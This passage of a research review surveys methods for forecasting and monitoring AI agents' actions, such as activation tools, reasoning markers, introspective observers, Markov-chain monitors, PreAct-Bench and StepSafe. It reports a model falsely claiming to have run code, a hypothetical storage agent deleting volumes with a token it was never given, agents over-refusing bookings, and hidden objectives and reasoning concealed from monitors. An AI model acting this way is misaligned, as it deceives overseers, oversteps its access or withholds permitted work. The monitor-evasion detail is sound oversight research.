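The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the chance that the predictor assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
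|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's clearly worse. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it rarely connected them. Karvonen and colleagues found that the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did matter. The descriptions also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not.

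In one of the cases, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma made a tool call requesting the goals of a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The activation descriptions suggested that Gemma was listing famous streamers, which led Opus to replace a correct prediction with a wrong one.

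These results come mostly from chat prompts, with about 9% from transcripts that include system prompts or tool use, and they concern the causes of behaviour rather than the next action. The same kinds of tool did help in earlier studies, where researchers had trained a hidden quirk into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a quirk stands out in the activations because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. Activation tools may therefore be more useful for finding a hidden objective than for predicting how an agent will react to a file it has just opened.

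### How a simulator can bypass the explanation

The simulatability test assumes that the observer uses the explanation. But Poché and colleagues found, with text-sorting programs, that a language model acting as the observer can score well by sorting the texts itself. An earlier remedy replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the model would have to learn each label's meaning from the explanations.

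Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They deliberately wrote an explanation that revealed only which category each label stood for, for instance that "Class_0" meant "surgeon", and nothing about how the program made its decisions. It scored higher than every real explanation method they compared it with. Telling the observing model to imitate the program did not solve the original problem either, and generally lowered its scores. Their observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may make better use of explanations.

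This kind of leak is a flaw in the test for a researcher who wants to understand an agent, but it is less of a problem for an overseer who only needs a warning. If the storage agent writes that it is about to delete volume 3, the overseer doesn't learn its motives but does get the warning, provided the agent then does what it wrote.

### Markers in the agent's written reasoning

An agent's written reasoning does not reliably state its next action. Karvonen and colleagues studied models that reason before answering and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even when the reasoning was visible. The reasoning can also be thousands of words long, with the intended action somewhere in the middle.

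Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, trained models to insert markers at important points in their reasoning. One marker introduces the model's current best answer, and two others signal that it will continue or stop reasoning. To create training examples, they cut the reasoning off at each step, made the model answer immediately, and inserted that answer into the text wherever it had changed. A marked answer therefore shows what the agent would do if it had to act at that moment. Prompting alone did not get models to produce the markers.

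The researchers tested the idea in a grid world where an agent collects objects while avoiding hazards such as lava, and fails if it breaks the safety rule too often. The agent, based on the Qwen3-8B model, succeeded in 46% of runs both before and after it was trained to mark actions in its reasoning, so the markers alone did not make it safer. They then added a monitor that checked each marked action and remembered the latest safe one. If the agent's reasoning ended in an unsafe action, the monitor substituted the safe one, or did nothing if there was none. With the monitor, the agent succeeded in 96% of runs. In more than 80% of the cases where the reasoning ended in an unsafe action, the agent had marked a safe one earlier.

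The extra safety reduced average reward from 4.64 to 3.99 on a measure that ignored safety failures. When the researchers counted failed runs as zero, average reward rose from 2.45 to 3.99.

The monitor's rules account for much of this success. Cui and colleagues had built them from the outcomes of earlier runs in the same game, and the monitor scored 99.5% on F1, a measure that falls with both false alarms and missed cases. When they trained a language model to do the classification instead, its F1 score never rose above 66% with the markers or 49% without them. The markers give a monitor something specific to check, but it still needs a way to determine what is dangerous. In a grid world, looking up the tile can be enough, but whether it is safe to delete a storage volume depends on facts that are not in the command.

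The agent may also abandon an action after it has been marked. The monitor could rescue so many runs because the agent often considered a safe action and then chose an unsafe one, so a reviewer who sees a safe candidate early on can't assume the agent will take it. The markers were more stable on competition maths problems, where the models abandoned a correct answer in fewer than 3% of traces.

Training the agent further by penalizing it for marking unsafe actions could teach it to hide misbehaviour in its reasoning instead of avoiding it. Cui and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of pressure had that effect, so they applied their oversight training to the monitor and left the agent's reasoning alone.

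### Asking the agent about itself

An overseer could also ask the agent what it will do next, but developers do not usually train models to answer such questions accurately. An overseer has little reason to trust what an agent says it will do if it misreports what it has already done. In one example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a model claimed to have run code when it had not, and repeated the claim when the user asked about it.

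That work trained a separate role, called the observer, into the Qwen3.6-27B model. The observer shares the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with the assistant, the role that talks to users, so it can draw on the same computations that produce the assistant's behaviour. An overseer can question the observer before the assistant responds, to get a forecast of what the assistant will do, or afterwards, to get a description of what it did.

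To train the observer to make forecasts, the researchers sampled five responses to each prompt and had another model write questions and answers about them. The observer learned to answer those questions from the prompt alone. In a later stage, it estimated how likely a behaviour would be if the prompt were edited, and earned more reward the closer its estimate came to the measured rate.

The main results, however, concern finished transcripts. The observer had to detect, among other things, whether the assistant had lied or bent its judgement to please the user. These are the average AUROC scores:

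| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained for general honesty | 0.864 |
| Different model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

These scores do not measure how accurately the observer forecasts, although training on forecasting questions did help it judge. Observers trained on both forecasting questions and questions about completed responses scored 0.904, compared with 0.890 for those trained only on questions about completed responses. The test closest to an agent overseer's job, deciding whether a proposed coding action was cheating, had only 40 cases. When the observer reasoned before answering, its average score fell to 0.823, about the same as that of an outside model that also reasoned.

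The case for asking the agent rather than an outside model depends on the agent having inside knowledge of itself. To test this, the researchers trained two larger models on the same questions about Qwen. These models scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that sharing weights helps. But a different outside model scored 0.828 without this training, so the low scores may partly reflect how badly the training suited those two models.

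Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a similar test. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model's behaviour was predicted about as well by the other model as by itself. Training made both models much better at the task, roughly matching Claude Opus 4.8, but they seem to have learned this from the examples rather than through introspection. It is still unclear whether an agent has any information about its next action that a well-informed outsider lacks.

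### Training an agent to forecast its own actions

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, trained agents to forecast as well as act. During ordinary trial-and-error training, their method, CoPE, adds an instruction asking the agent to write out its current action and its next K actions, without seeing the results in between. It then trains the agent to match what happened in successful runs. K = 2 worked best of the settings they tried, and performance dropped slightly at K = 4.

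Forecasting practice made the agents better at their tasks. Adding it to otherwise identical training raised the success rate from 64.5% to 72.5% on simulated science experiments, from 64.5% to 77.0% on online shopping, and from 41.7% to 55.4% on the standard set of tasks involving everyday apps. These figures measure task success, not the accuracy of the forecasts. After training, the agent acts one step at a time and produces no forecasts.

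An overseer who turned the forecasts back on would have to interpret them carefully. The added instruction changes the model's input, so even its forecast of the current action can differ from what it does without the instruction. A larger problem is that the forecaster learns only from successful runs. Its ideal forecast is

P(actions | h_t, success) ∝ P(actions | h_t) × P(success | h_t, actions)

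Suppose the storage agent is equally likely to ask the employee for access or to delete a volume with the borrowed token. Asking leads to success 90% of the time and deleting only 10% of the time. The forecaster would then give deletion a probability of

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10

although the true chance is 50%. Forecasts of this kind understate the actions that lead to failure, which are the ones an overseer most needs to hear about.

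Including failed runs would fix the bias, but when Yu and colleagues tried it, the agent stopped earning any reward after the first few training steps. The forecaster and the agent share one network, so learning to predict failures also taught the agent to fail. A developer who wanted forecasts for oversight could avoid this by training a separate forecaster without updating the agent. Yu and colleagues did build a separate forecaster, but they used it to help an agent choose among eight candidate actions. It raised the success rate of an agent that had not been trained to forecast from 69.0% to 72.0%, which suggests that such forecasts can be informative.

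### When a forecast changes the behaviour

When the forecaster and the agent share a network, a forecast can also become self-fulfilling. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, Yu and colleagues' method lowered the success rate from 26.2% to 16.2%. In 38% of these tasks, the agent was supposed to leave the booking database unchanged, usually by refusing the request. Early in training, it succeeded at 52% of those tasks but only 8.9% of the tasks that required a change. Most of the successful runs were therefore refusals, and the forecaster learned to predict them. The agent then began refusing requests it should have carried out, which left even fewer successful changes to learn from.

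Training the Qwen observer also changed the assistant, whose answers to direct questions about its behaviour improved from 0.776 to 0.892. The observer's own score fell from 0.907 to 0.899, possibly because it had learned to describe the assistant as it was before the training. Karvonen and colleagues kept such changes very small on ordinary prompts by penalising departures from the original model's behaviour, though the penalty did not make the model's predictions about itself more accurate.

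Even without further training, a question can influence an agent that reads it. If the overseer asks the storage agent whether it is about to delete volume 3, the question becomes part of the history the agent uses to choose its next action. The agent might take it as a warning or a suggestion. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* avoids this by keeping the observer's questions and answers out of the assistant's history. An overseer could do much the same with an ordinary agent by questioning a copy of it.

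Acting on a forecast makes it harder to check. If the overseer revokes the token because a forecast gave a high chance of deletion, no deletion follows, whether or not the forecast was right. Chung and colleagues warn that false alarms could lead people to shut agents down without good reason, and an overseer who always intervenes would never discover how many alarms were false. One way to find out is to run a copy of the agent from the same point in an isolated test environment, where it can delete a volume without harming anyone.

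## Predicting where a sequence of actions will end

An overseer who wants to protect the storage volumes may not care whether the agent lists, reads or queries next, as long as the run does not end with the company's data gone. Outcome prediction estimates the probability of that ending from the trace prefix:

P(run ends in harm | h_t)

At the same point in a run, outcome prediction and next-action prediction can give very different impressions of the danger.

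### A chain of four states

Suppose an agent is always in one of four states. In the "safe" state, it does routine work. In the "risky" state, it has something it could use to do damage, such as the borrowed token in the storage example. The other two states are final: the agent has either finished the job or caused harm. The table gives invented probabilities for the next step.

| Current state | Safe next | Risky next | Finished next | Harm next |
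|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Risky | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |

This is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. "Finished" and "harm" are absorbing states, so a run that enters one never leaves it.

Let s be the probability of eventual harm from the safe state and r the probability from the risky state. Each is an average over the possible next steps:

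s = 0.85s + 0.05r + 0.10 × 0

r = 0.50s + 0.30r + 0.20 × 1

The first equation simplifies to 0.15s = 0.05r, so s = r/3. Substituting this into the second gives 0.7r = r/6 + 0.2, so r = 0.375 and s = 0.125.

An agent in the safe state therefore has a 12.5% chance of eventually causing harm, although its next step is never harmful. In the risky state the chance is 37.5%, although the agent's most likely next step is to return to the safe state. A forecaster who knew every number in the table and always named the most likely next state would predict "safe" from either state.

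The chance of harm also depends on how far ahead the overseer looks. Within five steps, it is 4.2% from the safe state and 30.5% from the risky one. For an agent in the safe state, about two thirds of the total chance of harm comes after those five steps.

Even perfect knowledge of the chain does not prevent false alarms. A third of the runs that start in the safe state become risky at some point, including every run that ends in harm. An overseer who raised an alarm whenever an agent first became risky would catch every harmful run, but 62.5% of the alarms would be false. No one could tell at that moment which runs will end in harm, because the outcome is not yet determined.

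### Estimating the chances from traces

Developers can estimate a real agent's table of probabilities from recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, originally named Pro2Guard, that does this. An expert first writes a few yes-or-no questions about the situation. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state.

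The software then counts how often the agent moved from each state to every other state. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 of those times. The estimated probability of that move is 31/184, or about 17%.

With few traces, some possible moves never appear, and a plain count would give them a probability of zero. ProbGuard can correct for this by adding one to the count of every move that the expert considers possible:

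estimated probability = (times the agent made this move + 1) / (times it moved on from this state + number of possible moves)

While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the agent's current state and calculates the probability that the rest of the run will stay safe. If that probability falls below a threshold, θ, the monitor intervenes. A higher θ makes the monitor intervene at lower levels of risk.

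Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot controlled by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In one mode, the monitor ended the run when it raised an alarm. Comparing results from this mode with unmonitored runs roughly shows how well the alarms separated bad runs from good ones. The last two columns show how far each rate fell relative to no monitoring.

| Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs avoided | Completions lost |
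|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% | – | – |
| 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 28% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 47% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 87% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 94% | 82% |

The strictest setting avoided 94% of the unsafe runs, but it also prevented 82% of the completions. At every threshold the monitor stopped a larger share of the bad runs than of the good ones, though the gap was never wide. In another mode, the monitor warned the agent instead of stopping it, and this left 14.1% of runs unsafe and 47.7% of tasks completed. Measuring whether warnings are correct does not show whether acting on them helps.

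Wang and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated self-driving car, whose software does not use a language model. They report warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation at θ = 0.7, but at that setting the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive they tested. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, and average warning times ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds across the seven scenarios. A monitor that always raises an alarm would give the longest warnings, so a warning time means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

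The estimates come from only 30 traces per task. Wang and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing the household probabilities to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would require between 530 and about 100,000 traces.

More traces would not fix a poor choice of states. If the expert defined only one state for "holding a token", the chain would give an agent that took the token from another project's folder the same chance of causing harm as one that received it from the employee.

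### How much the type of task gives away

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) applied Markov chains to office and technical work. They studied harm that builds up from acceptable steps, such as when an agent reads a confidential file, summarizes it and emails the summary to an outsider. They ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and collected 357 traces.

Their system tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. Twelve rules convert these into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, an agent reaches the violated level if it accesses sensitive data and then does something irreversible over the network.

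To calculate the chance of an eventual violation, Dhodapkar and Pishori use the standard matrix method, which solves equations like those for s and r all at once:

N = (I − Q)^(-1)

B = N × R

Q contains the probabilities of moving between the states that are not endings, R contains the probabilities of moving from those states straight to an ending, and I is the identity matrix. N gives the average number of steps the agent spends in each state, and B gives the probability of each ending. In the four-state chain, an agent that starts safe spends an average of 0.625 steps in the risky state. Each of those steps has a 0.2 chance of harm, so the probability of ending in harm is 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.125, as before.

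Dhodapkar and Pishori's own chain has no "finished" state, so a run can end only in a violation. The method therefore gives a 100% chance of eventual violation from every state, and they conclude that any agent left unsupervised indefinitely will eventually violate safety. The four-state chain would also give 100% if it had no "finished" state and an agent in the safe state stayed there 95% of the time. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents complete their tasks and stop, and their monitor instead uses the chance of a violation within a limited number of steps.

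The chance of a violation within five steps varied greatly with the type of task. In research and communication tasks, it was 85.1% for an agent at the mild level and 96.9% for one at the elevated level. In data handling, it was between 56% and 67%. In system administration and debugging, it was below 5% whatever the agent's level. Pooling all the tasks made the mild level look more dangerous than the critical one, at 46.3% against 29.5%, partly because mild states were especially common in communication tasks.

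The finished monitor uses a separate chain for each type of task. The table compares it with other methods on 72 test runs, 38 of which ended in a violation.

| Method | Violations detected | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Markov monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Claude Haiku judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Haiku also seeing recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Flagging certain tools by name | 44.7% | 55.9% |

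The Markov monitor's warnings came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation, but the type of task alone could account for most of its success. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with only 6 of the 157 other runs. The monitor did no better than a rule that raises an alarm at the start of every communication or data-handling run, without looking at any actions. That rule would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and raise false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). An overseer whose agent handles only communication tasks would learn nothing from the rule, because it would raise an alarm on every run. The overall figures do not show whether the monitor would be more useful to that overseer.

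The definition of a violation is also crude. The system checks which tool the agent used but not what it sent, so an email counts as a leak even if the agent removed the confidential parts first. Dhodapkar and Pishori accept that this may have inflated the rate for communication tasks. The same rules define the warning levels and the violation, so the monitor predicts its own later classification rather than an independent judgement of harm.

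In one of their checks, better next-step prediction did not improve outcome prediction. When the chain used the previous risk level as well as the current one, its accuracy at predicting the next level rose from 75.3% to 81.6%, but the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed exactly the same.

### Recognizing preparation for harm

A monitor built on a Markov chain can use only the facts its designers chose to track, whereas a language model can read the whole trace so far and judge where it seems to be heading. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests this ability with 1,000 paired trajectories from academia, law and contracts, cybersecurity, politics and daily life.

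For each pair, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote two versions of the same task, each as 5 to 10 steps in ordinary language. In one version the agent works honestly, and in the other it pursues a hidden objective through steps that look acceptable individually. In a university admissions example, the agent publishes the criteria, revises the weights in the scoring scheme and discusses how well applicants fit with individual professors. Together, these steps make it easier to favour candidates with ties to particular staff.

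The researchers replaced telltale phrases such as "frame as" with neutral wording, and cut each unethical trajectory just before its first overtly unethical step. The observer has to say whether the full trajectory is ethical or unethical. The score combines two quantities:

precision = the share of "unethical" answers that are correct

recall = the share of unethical trajectories that the observer identifies

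F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Prefix Foresight F1 is the F1 score of an observer who sees only the first p% of the steps before the cut. Because half the trajectories are unethical, an observer who always answers "unethical" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. The table shows averages over the five fields.

| Observer | All steps before the cut | First 40% of those steps |
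|---|---|---|
| People | 0.907 | – |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 0.258 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | – |
| Qwen3-30B without reasoning | 0.796 | 0.266 |
| Classifier reading Llama 3.3 70B's activations | 0.774 | 0.044 |
| Always answering "unethical" | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o | 0.613 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3Guard (three sizes) | 0.175–0.261 | 0.040–0.150 |

GPT-5-mini scored 0.852, but the researchers left it out of the ranking because it had generated the trajectories. The Qwen3Guard models are guardrails, which are trained specifically to flag harmful text. They seldom detected harm that wasn't visible in any single step, and they scored far below an observer who always raises the alarm.

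Most models did much worse with shorter prefixes. In a trajectory with six steps before the cut, 40% is only about two steps, and two innocent-looking steps may contain little evidence of where the trajectory will end. A low F1 score at that point mainly means that the model rarely raised an alarm, which may have been reasonable. GPT-4o did better with the shorter prefix, which is odd because the longer one contains everything in it.

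Switching on written reasoning lowered the scores of all four sizes of Qwen3. The largest model's score fell from 0.796 to 0.588, and the 8-billion-parameter model's fell from 0.727 to 0.627. The researchers had GPT-5-mini classify the reasoning behind the missed cases. In many of them, the model treated formal procedure as a sign of good intentions, or assessed each step separately and overlooked the pattern. For instance, one model approved of inviting a junior colleague to help review a paper because the editor had agreed to it.

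The researchers also asked people to rate how likely each trajectory was to end unethically, from 0 to 5, and derived comparable ratings from the models by sampling their answers ten times. Reasoning did bring the ratings from the 8-billion-parameter and largest Qwen3 models closer to people's. Without it, the models' ratings tended towards the extremes, while people used the whole scale.

The trajectories are limited evidence about real agents because one model generated all of them, in English, and real agents that misbehave may leave different clues. Each trajectory also has a fixed ending, whereas a real agent that has taken the same steps could still reach different endings, as in the four-state chain.

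### How well people foresee the ending

The human score of 0.907 suggests that people can often spot preparation for harm, but it probably overstates their ability. It comes from a sample of 40 of the 200 trajectories in each field, with at least two annotators for each. The annotators all had degrees, and those who judged law or cybersecurity had backgrounds in the field. The researchers then removed anyone with an F1 below 0.3, which raised the average.

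The annotators also disagreed fairly often, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.464, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On complete trajectories, where the unethical step was visible, people's scores averaged only 0.831. More evidence should not make people worse at the task, so the higher score on the shortened trajectories warrants some caution.

An earlier experiment gave a less encouraging result, although people only had to predict success or failure. In *Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), 119 students played a video game about landing a spaceship between two flags. After 30 practice rounds, they watched the first 50% to 75% of each recorded landing and guessed whether it would succeed. A person controlled the spaceship in half the recordings, and a neural network trained by trial and error controlled it in the other half.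 In each half, 60% of the landings succeeded.

When the students knew who was flying, they correctly predicted 61.6% of the AI's successes and 54.2% of its failures. For the human pilot, the figures were 69.8% and 65.9%. They predicted about 59% of the AI's landings correctly overall, slightly fewer than someone who always guessed "success" would have. Hiding the pilot's identity made little difference, which suggests that the AI was harder to predict because of how it flew. People tended to steady the ship above the landing pad and come straight down, while the AI often landed outside the flags and slid in between them.

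On average, the students thought they had predicted both pilots equally well, although the AI was harder to predict. Those who were better at landing the ship themselves were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate. Kandul and colleagues gave no feedback during the prediction stage, so the experiment does not show whether people could learn to predict the AI better by seeing how its landings ended. An overseer who watches an agent for months does get that feedback if the outcomes become known.

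### Base rates and false alarms

Half the trajectories in *PreAct-Bench* are unethical, and slightly more than half of the test runs in *SafetyDrift* ended in a violation. Harm is usually much rarer in practice, so an overseer would have less reason to trust an alarm there.

*PreAct-Bench* illustrates this with a base rate of 8%, its estimate of the share of user requests that are malicious. It acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for how often agents misbehave. Suppose a detector flags 90% of bad cases (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of good ones (its specificity). Of 100 cases, 8 are bad, and the detector flags about 7 of them. It also flags about 9 of the 92 good cases, so only 44% of its alarms are right.

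In general, for a base rate π, the share of alarms that are right is

precision = (π × sensitivity) / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))

The table applies this formula to the same detector at different base rates.

| Base rate of harm | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 8% | 44% |
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

The detector has the same sensitivity and specificity in every row. At a base rate of 0.1%, an overseer would investigate about 110 false alarms for every real one, and might well stop paying attention before the real one came. Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few bad cases. At a base rate of 8%, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 44% to 47%, while raising specificity from 90% to 99% would increase it to 89%.

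The *SafetyDrift* monitor has a 94.7% detection rate and an 11.8% false-alarm rate. If only 8% of runs ended in a violation, 41% of its alarms would be correct. This assumes that both rates would stay the same, which is doubtful because they depend heavily on the mix of tasks.

Adjusting for the base rate can also change which model looks best. Gemma3-27B had a higher F1 score than GPT-5.4 and missed fewer of the unethical trajectories (13.9% compared with 30.8%), but at a base rate of 8%, only 35% of its alarms would be right. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in the test, so its estimated precision was 100%. An overseer with little time to investigate alarms would probably prefer GPT-5.4, while one facing a catastrophic harm might accept Gemma's false alarms to miss fewer unethical trajectories.

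The adjustment also makes one of the reasoning results look less bad. With reasoning switched on, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised fewer alarms. It missed 44.5% of the unethical trajectories, up from 31.8%, but the share of its alarms that would be right rose from 45% to 83%. The largest Qwen3 model missed 52.3% with reasoning, up from 26.8% without it, and its alarms were no more reliable.

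The researchers considered a monitor informative if it missed at most 25% of unethical trajectories and if, at the 8% base rate, at least 70% of its alarms were correct. None of the seven models in their main comparison met both conditions across all five fields, though GPT-5.4 met both in academia.

Monitoring a run continuously adds another source of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps will raise at least one false alarm in 33% of harmless 20-step runs if its errors are independent. The true figure could be lower, because errors on neighbouring steps are often related. For example, the same harmless file may look suspicious each time the agent opens it. A developer should therefore measure false alarms over whole runs as well as single steps.

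### Forecasts that abstain

A monitor could also reduce false alarms by making no forecast when the evidence is weak. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) presents a predictor with this option, called Precog-RM. It forecasts whether an agent will complete its task, based on earlier runs of the same task whose outcomes are known.

Precog-RM converts each action and each result into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network then combines these into a single point for the whole run. The predictor averages the points of the earlier successful runs and, separately, those of the failed ones. If a new run lies at distance d_s from the successful average and d_f from the failed one, then

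P(success) = e^(−d_s) / (e^(−d_s) + e^(−d_f))

A run equally far from the successful and failed averages gets a 50% chance of success, and a run 2.2 units closer to the successful average gets 90%. The predictor ignores the agent's written reasoning because Gill and colleagues found that it added no information beyond the actions and results.

They trained a version for unfinished runs that predicts success or failure only when the probability of one of them passes a threshold. The table shows how often it made a prediction and how often those predictions were correct, on simulated customer-service tasks and on tasks that require a series of function calls.

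| Tasks | Threshold | Runs with a forecast | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 80% | 69% | 74% |
| Customer service | 90% | 45% | 84% |
| Function calls | 80% | 56% | 77% |
| Function calls | 90% | 37% | 90% |

The higher threshold gave fewer but more accurate forecasts. Three of the four accuracy figures are below their thresholds, so the stated probabilities were somewhat overconfident. Ending each run as soon as the predictor committed at the 90% threshold would have saved 20% of all steps in customer service and 16% in function calling. If the runs stopped this way were of average length, they had a little over 40% of their steps left when the predictor committed.

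On a third set of tasks, in which the agent plays a doctor making a diagnosis, the forecasts were close to chance at every threshold. The predictor abstained much more often on these tasks, making a forecast in only 25% of runs at the 80% threshold. Gill and colleagues describe this as correct abstention, but it was only a partial success, because an overseer would still have received, for a quarter of the runs, high-confidence forecasts that were nearly useless.

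Gill and colleagues designed Precog-RM to save computing power during training by stopping runs early when their outcome already seems clear. A wrong forecast in that setting slightly reduces training quality, whereas an overseer's mistake could lead to the loss of a database. They also discarded tasks on which ten trial runs all succeeded or all failed, so the results provide little evidence about rare disasters. The predictor worked on agent models it had not seen in training, but on an unfamiliar kind of task it did no better than an untrained network.

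It also needs examples of both outcomes, and most of the tests used at least four of each. For the storage agent, that would mean several earlier runs in which it destroyed the wrong volume. A company could create these safely only by letting the agent make the mistake in a simulated account.

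## The right moment to intervene

An overseer with a reliable forecast of harm still has to decide when to act on it. Waiting gives the overseer better evidence and makes them less likely to interrupt an agent that would have caused no trouble, but it also leaves less time to step in before the harm happens.

### The intervention window

The intervention window is the part of a run in which stepping in is both justified and useful. It opens at s, the first step at which the trace contains enough evidence, and closes at h, the last preventable step. An intervention at step t is timely if

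s ≤ t ≤ h

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses these landmarks to train a monitor, but they also apply to a human overseer. Suppose the storage agent uses the other project's token at step 6 to repeat the refused query and gets an answer. At step 7 it proposes deleting the largest volume, which holds the only copy of the company's accounts.

The refusal at step 3 is weak evidence, because credentials often expire. The search at step 4 is the first sign that the agent is trying to get around the refusal. That is enough to justify asking what the new credential is for, since a question does little harm. An overseer who can only end the run might reasonably wait until step 6, when the agent uses a token that nobody gave it.

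How late an overseer can intervene depends on the available controls. If the system holds deletions for approval, the overseer can intervene as late as step 7. An overseer who sees actions only after they have run must react to step 6 at the latest, and even earlier if stopping the agent takes several seconds. A snapshot stored out of the agent's reach would allow the overseer to intervene later.

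Some harms come without warning. When the agent deleted the oldest volume on its usual Friday, nothing earlier in the trace suggested that this week was different. The first possible evidence was the pending deletion, so s = h. The window was one step long, and without a gate the overseer would have had no window.

### The costs of acting too early or too late

Suppose that after step 5 the overseer estimates a 10% chance that the agent will try to delete the wrong volume. Interrupting the agent would delay the work by an hour. A reviewer at the gate would catch 95% of wrong deletions, with an hour's delay for each, and would approve all the harmless ones. The table gives the expected hours lost under each choice, depending on how many hours of work the company would need to replace the data.

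| Choice after step 5 | If the loss costs 100 hours | If the loss costs 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt now | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Wait for the gate | 0.6 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Wait without a gate | 10 hours | 100 hours |

The middle figure in the first column is 0.10 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100) = 0.595. With the smaller loss, the overseer should wait for the gate, where the evidence is stronger. With the larger loss, even a 5% chance of a mistake at the gate is too high, so the overseer should interrupt at step 5.

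Acting too early can also interrupt an agent that is about to correct itself. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 1,403 errors in recorded runs on desktop and web tasks. Agents recovered without help from 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. Half of the timed recoveries took at most two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. But the slowest took 78 steps, so an overseer who waits for an agent to recover could wait a long time.

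Duan and colleagues also built a predictor that estimates, when an error occurs, whether the agent will recover. It identified between 59% and 75% of the desktop errors that the agent would leave unresolved, depending on the agent's model. This could help an overseer decide when to offer assistance, but many of the errors were ones an agent can correct, such as typing into the wrong field. An agent cannot correct other errors, such as deleting the only copy of the accounts, by continuing to work.

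Length is a poor reason to end a run. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) switched off its monitoring system's rule for ending long runs after finding that 97.4% of tasks that went past 15 steps succeeded. A mistaken intervention can also cause damage. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), agents undid correct work after being falsely accused of errors, and a gate on irreversible actions reduced this over-correction by about 72%.

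Intervening too late may still help with repairs, but it can't prevent the harm. Gu and colleagues found that the guardrail Qwen3Guard flagged 43.7% of unsafe runs, but only 24.4% by the last step at which the harm could be prevented. A test that counted every alarm as a success would have made the guardrail look nearly twice as useful at preventing harm as it was.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) penalizes overseers for both kinds of mistake. Before each irreversible action in a simulated back office, a language model acting as overseer can let the agent proceed or replace the action with another. The overseer can intervene only once per run, so if it steps in over a minor doubt, it cannot do so again later. The level of risk alone does not determine whether to intervene. Zhang, Wan and colleagues point out in *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) that intervening may help in one situation but not in another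 with the same risk of failure.

### How StepSafe learns to act in time

StepSafe is a language model that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It reads the task, the rules the agent must follow, the trace so far and the pending action, then outputs Continue, Ask or Stop. Gu and colleagues trained two versions, based on Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna produced the training labels from complete recorded runs. In each unsafe run, it marked three points: s, h, and a boundary b between them, where the agent first breaks a rule. Two or all three can fall on the same step. A second model checked the labels. Because Luna had access to how each run ended, its labels may reflect early signs that a live overseer would have had no reason to notice.

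During training, the monitor works through a recorded run one action at a time. If it answers Continue, it moves to the next recorded action. If it answers Ask or Stop, the exercise ends. The score for each answer depends on the stage of the run. The table shows these stages for the storage example, with step 6 as the boundary.

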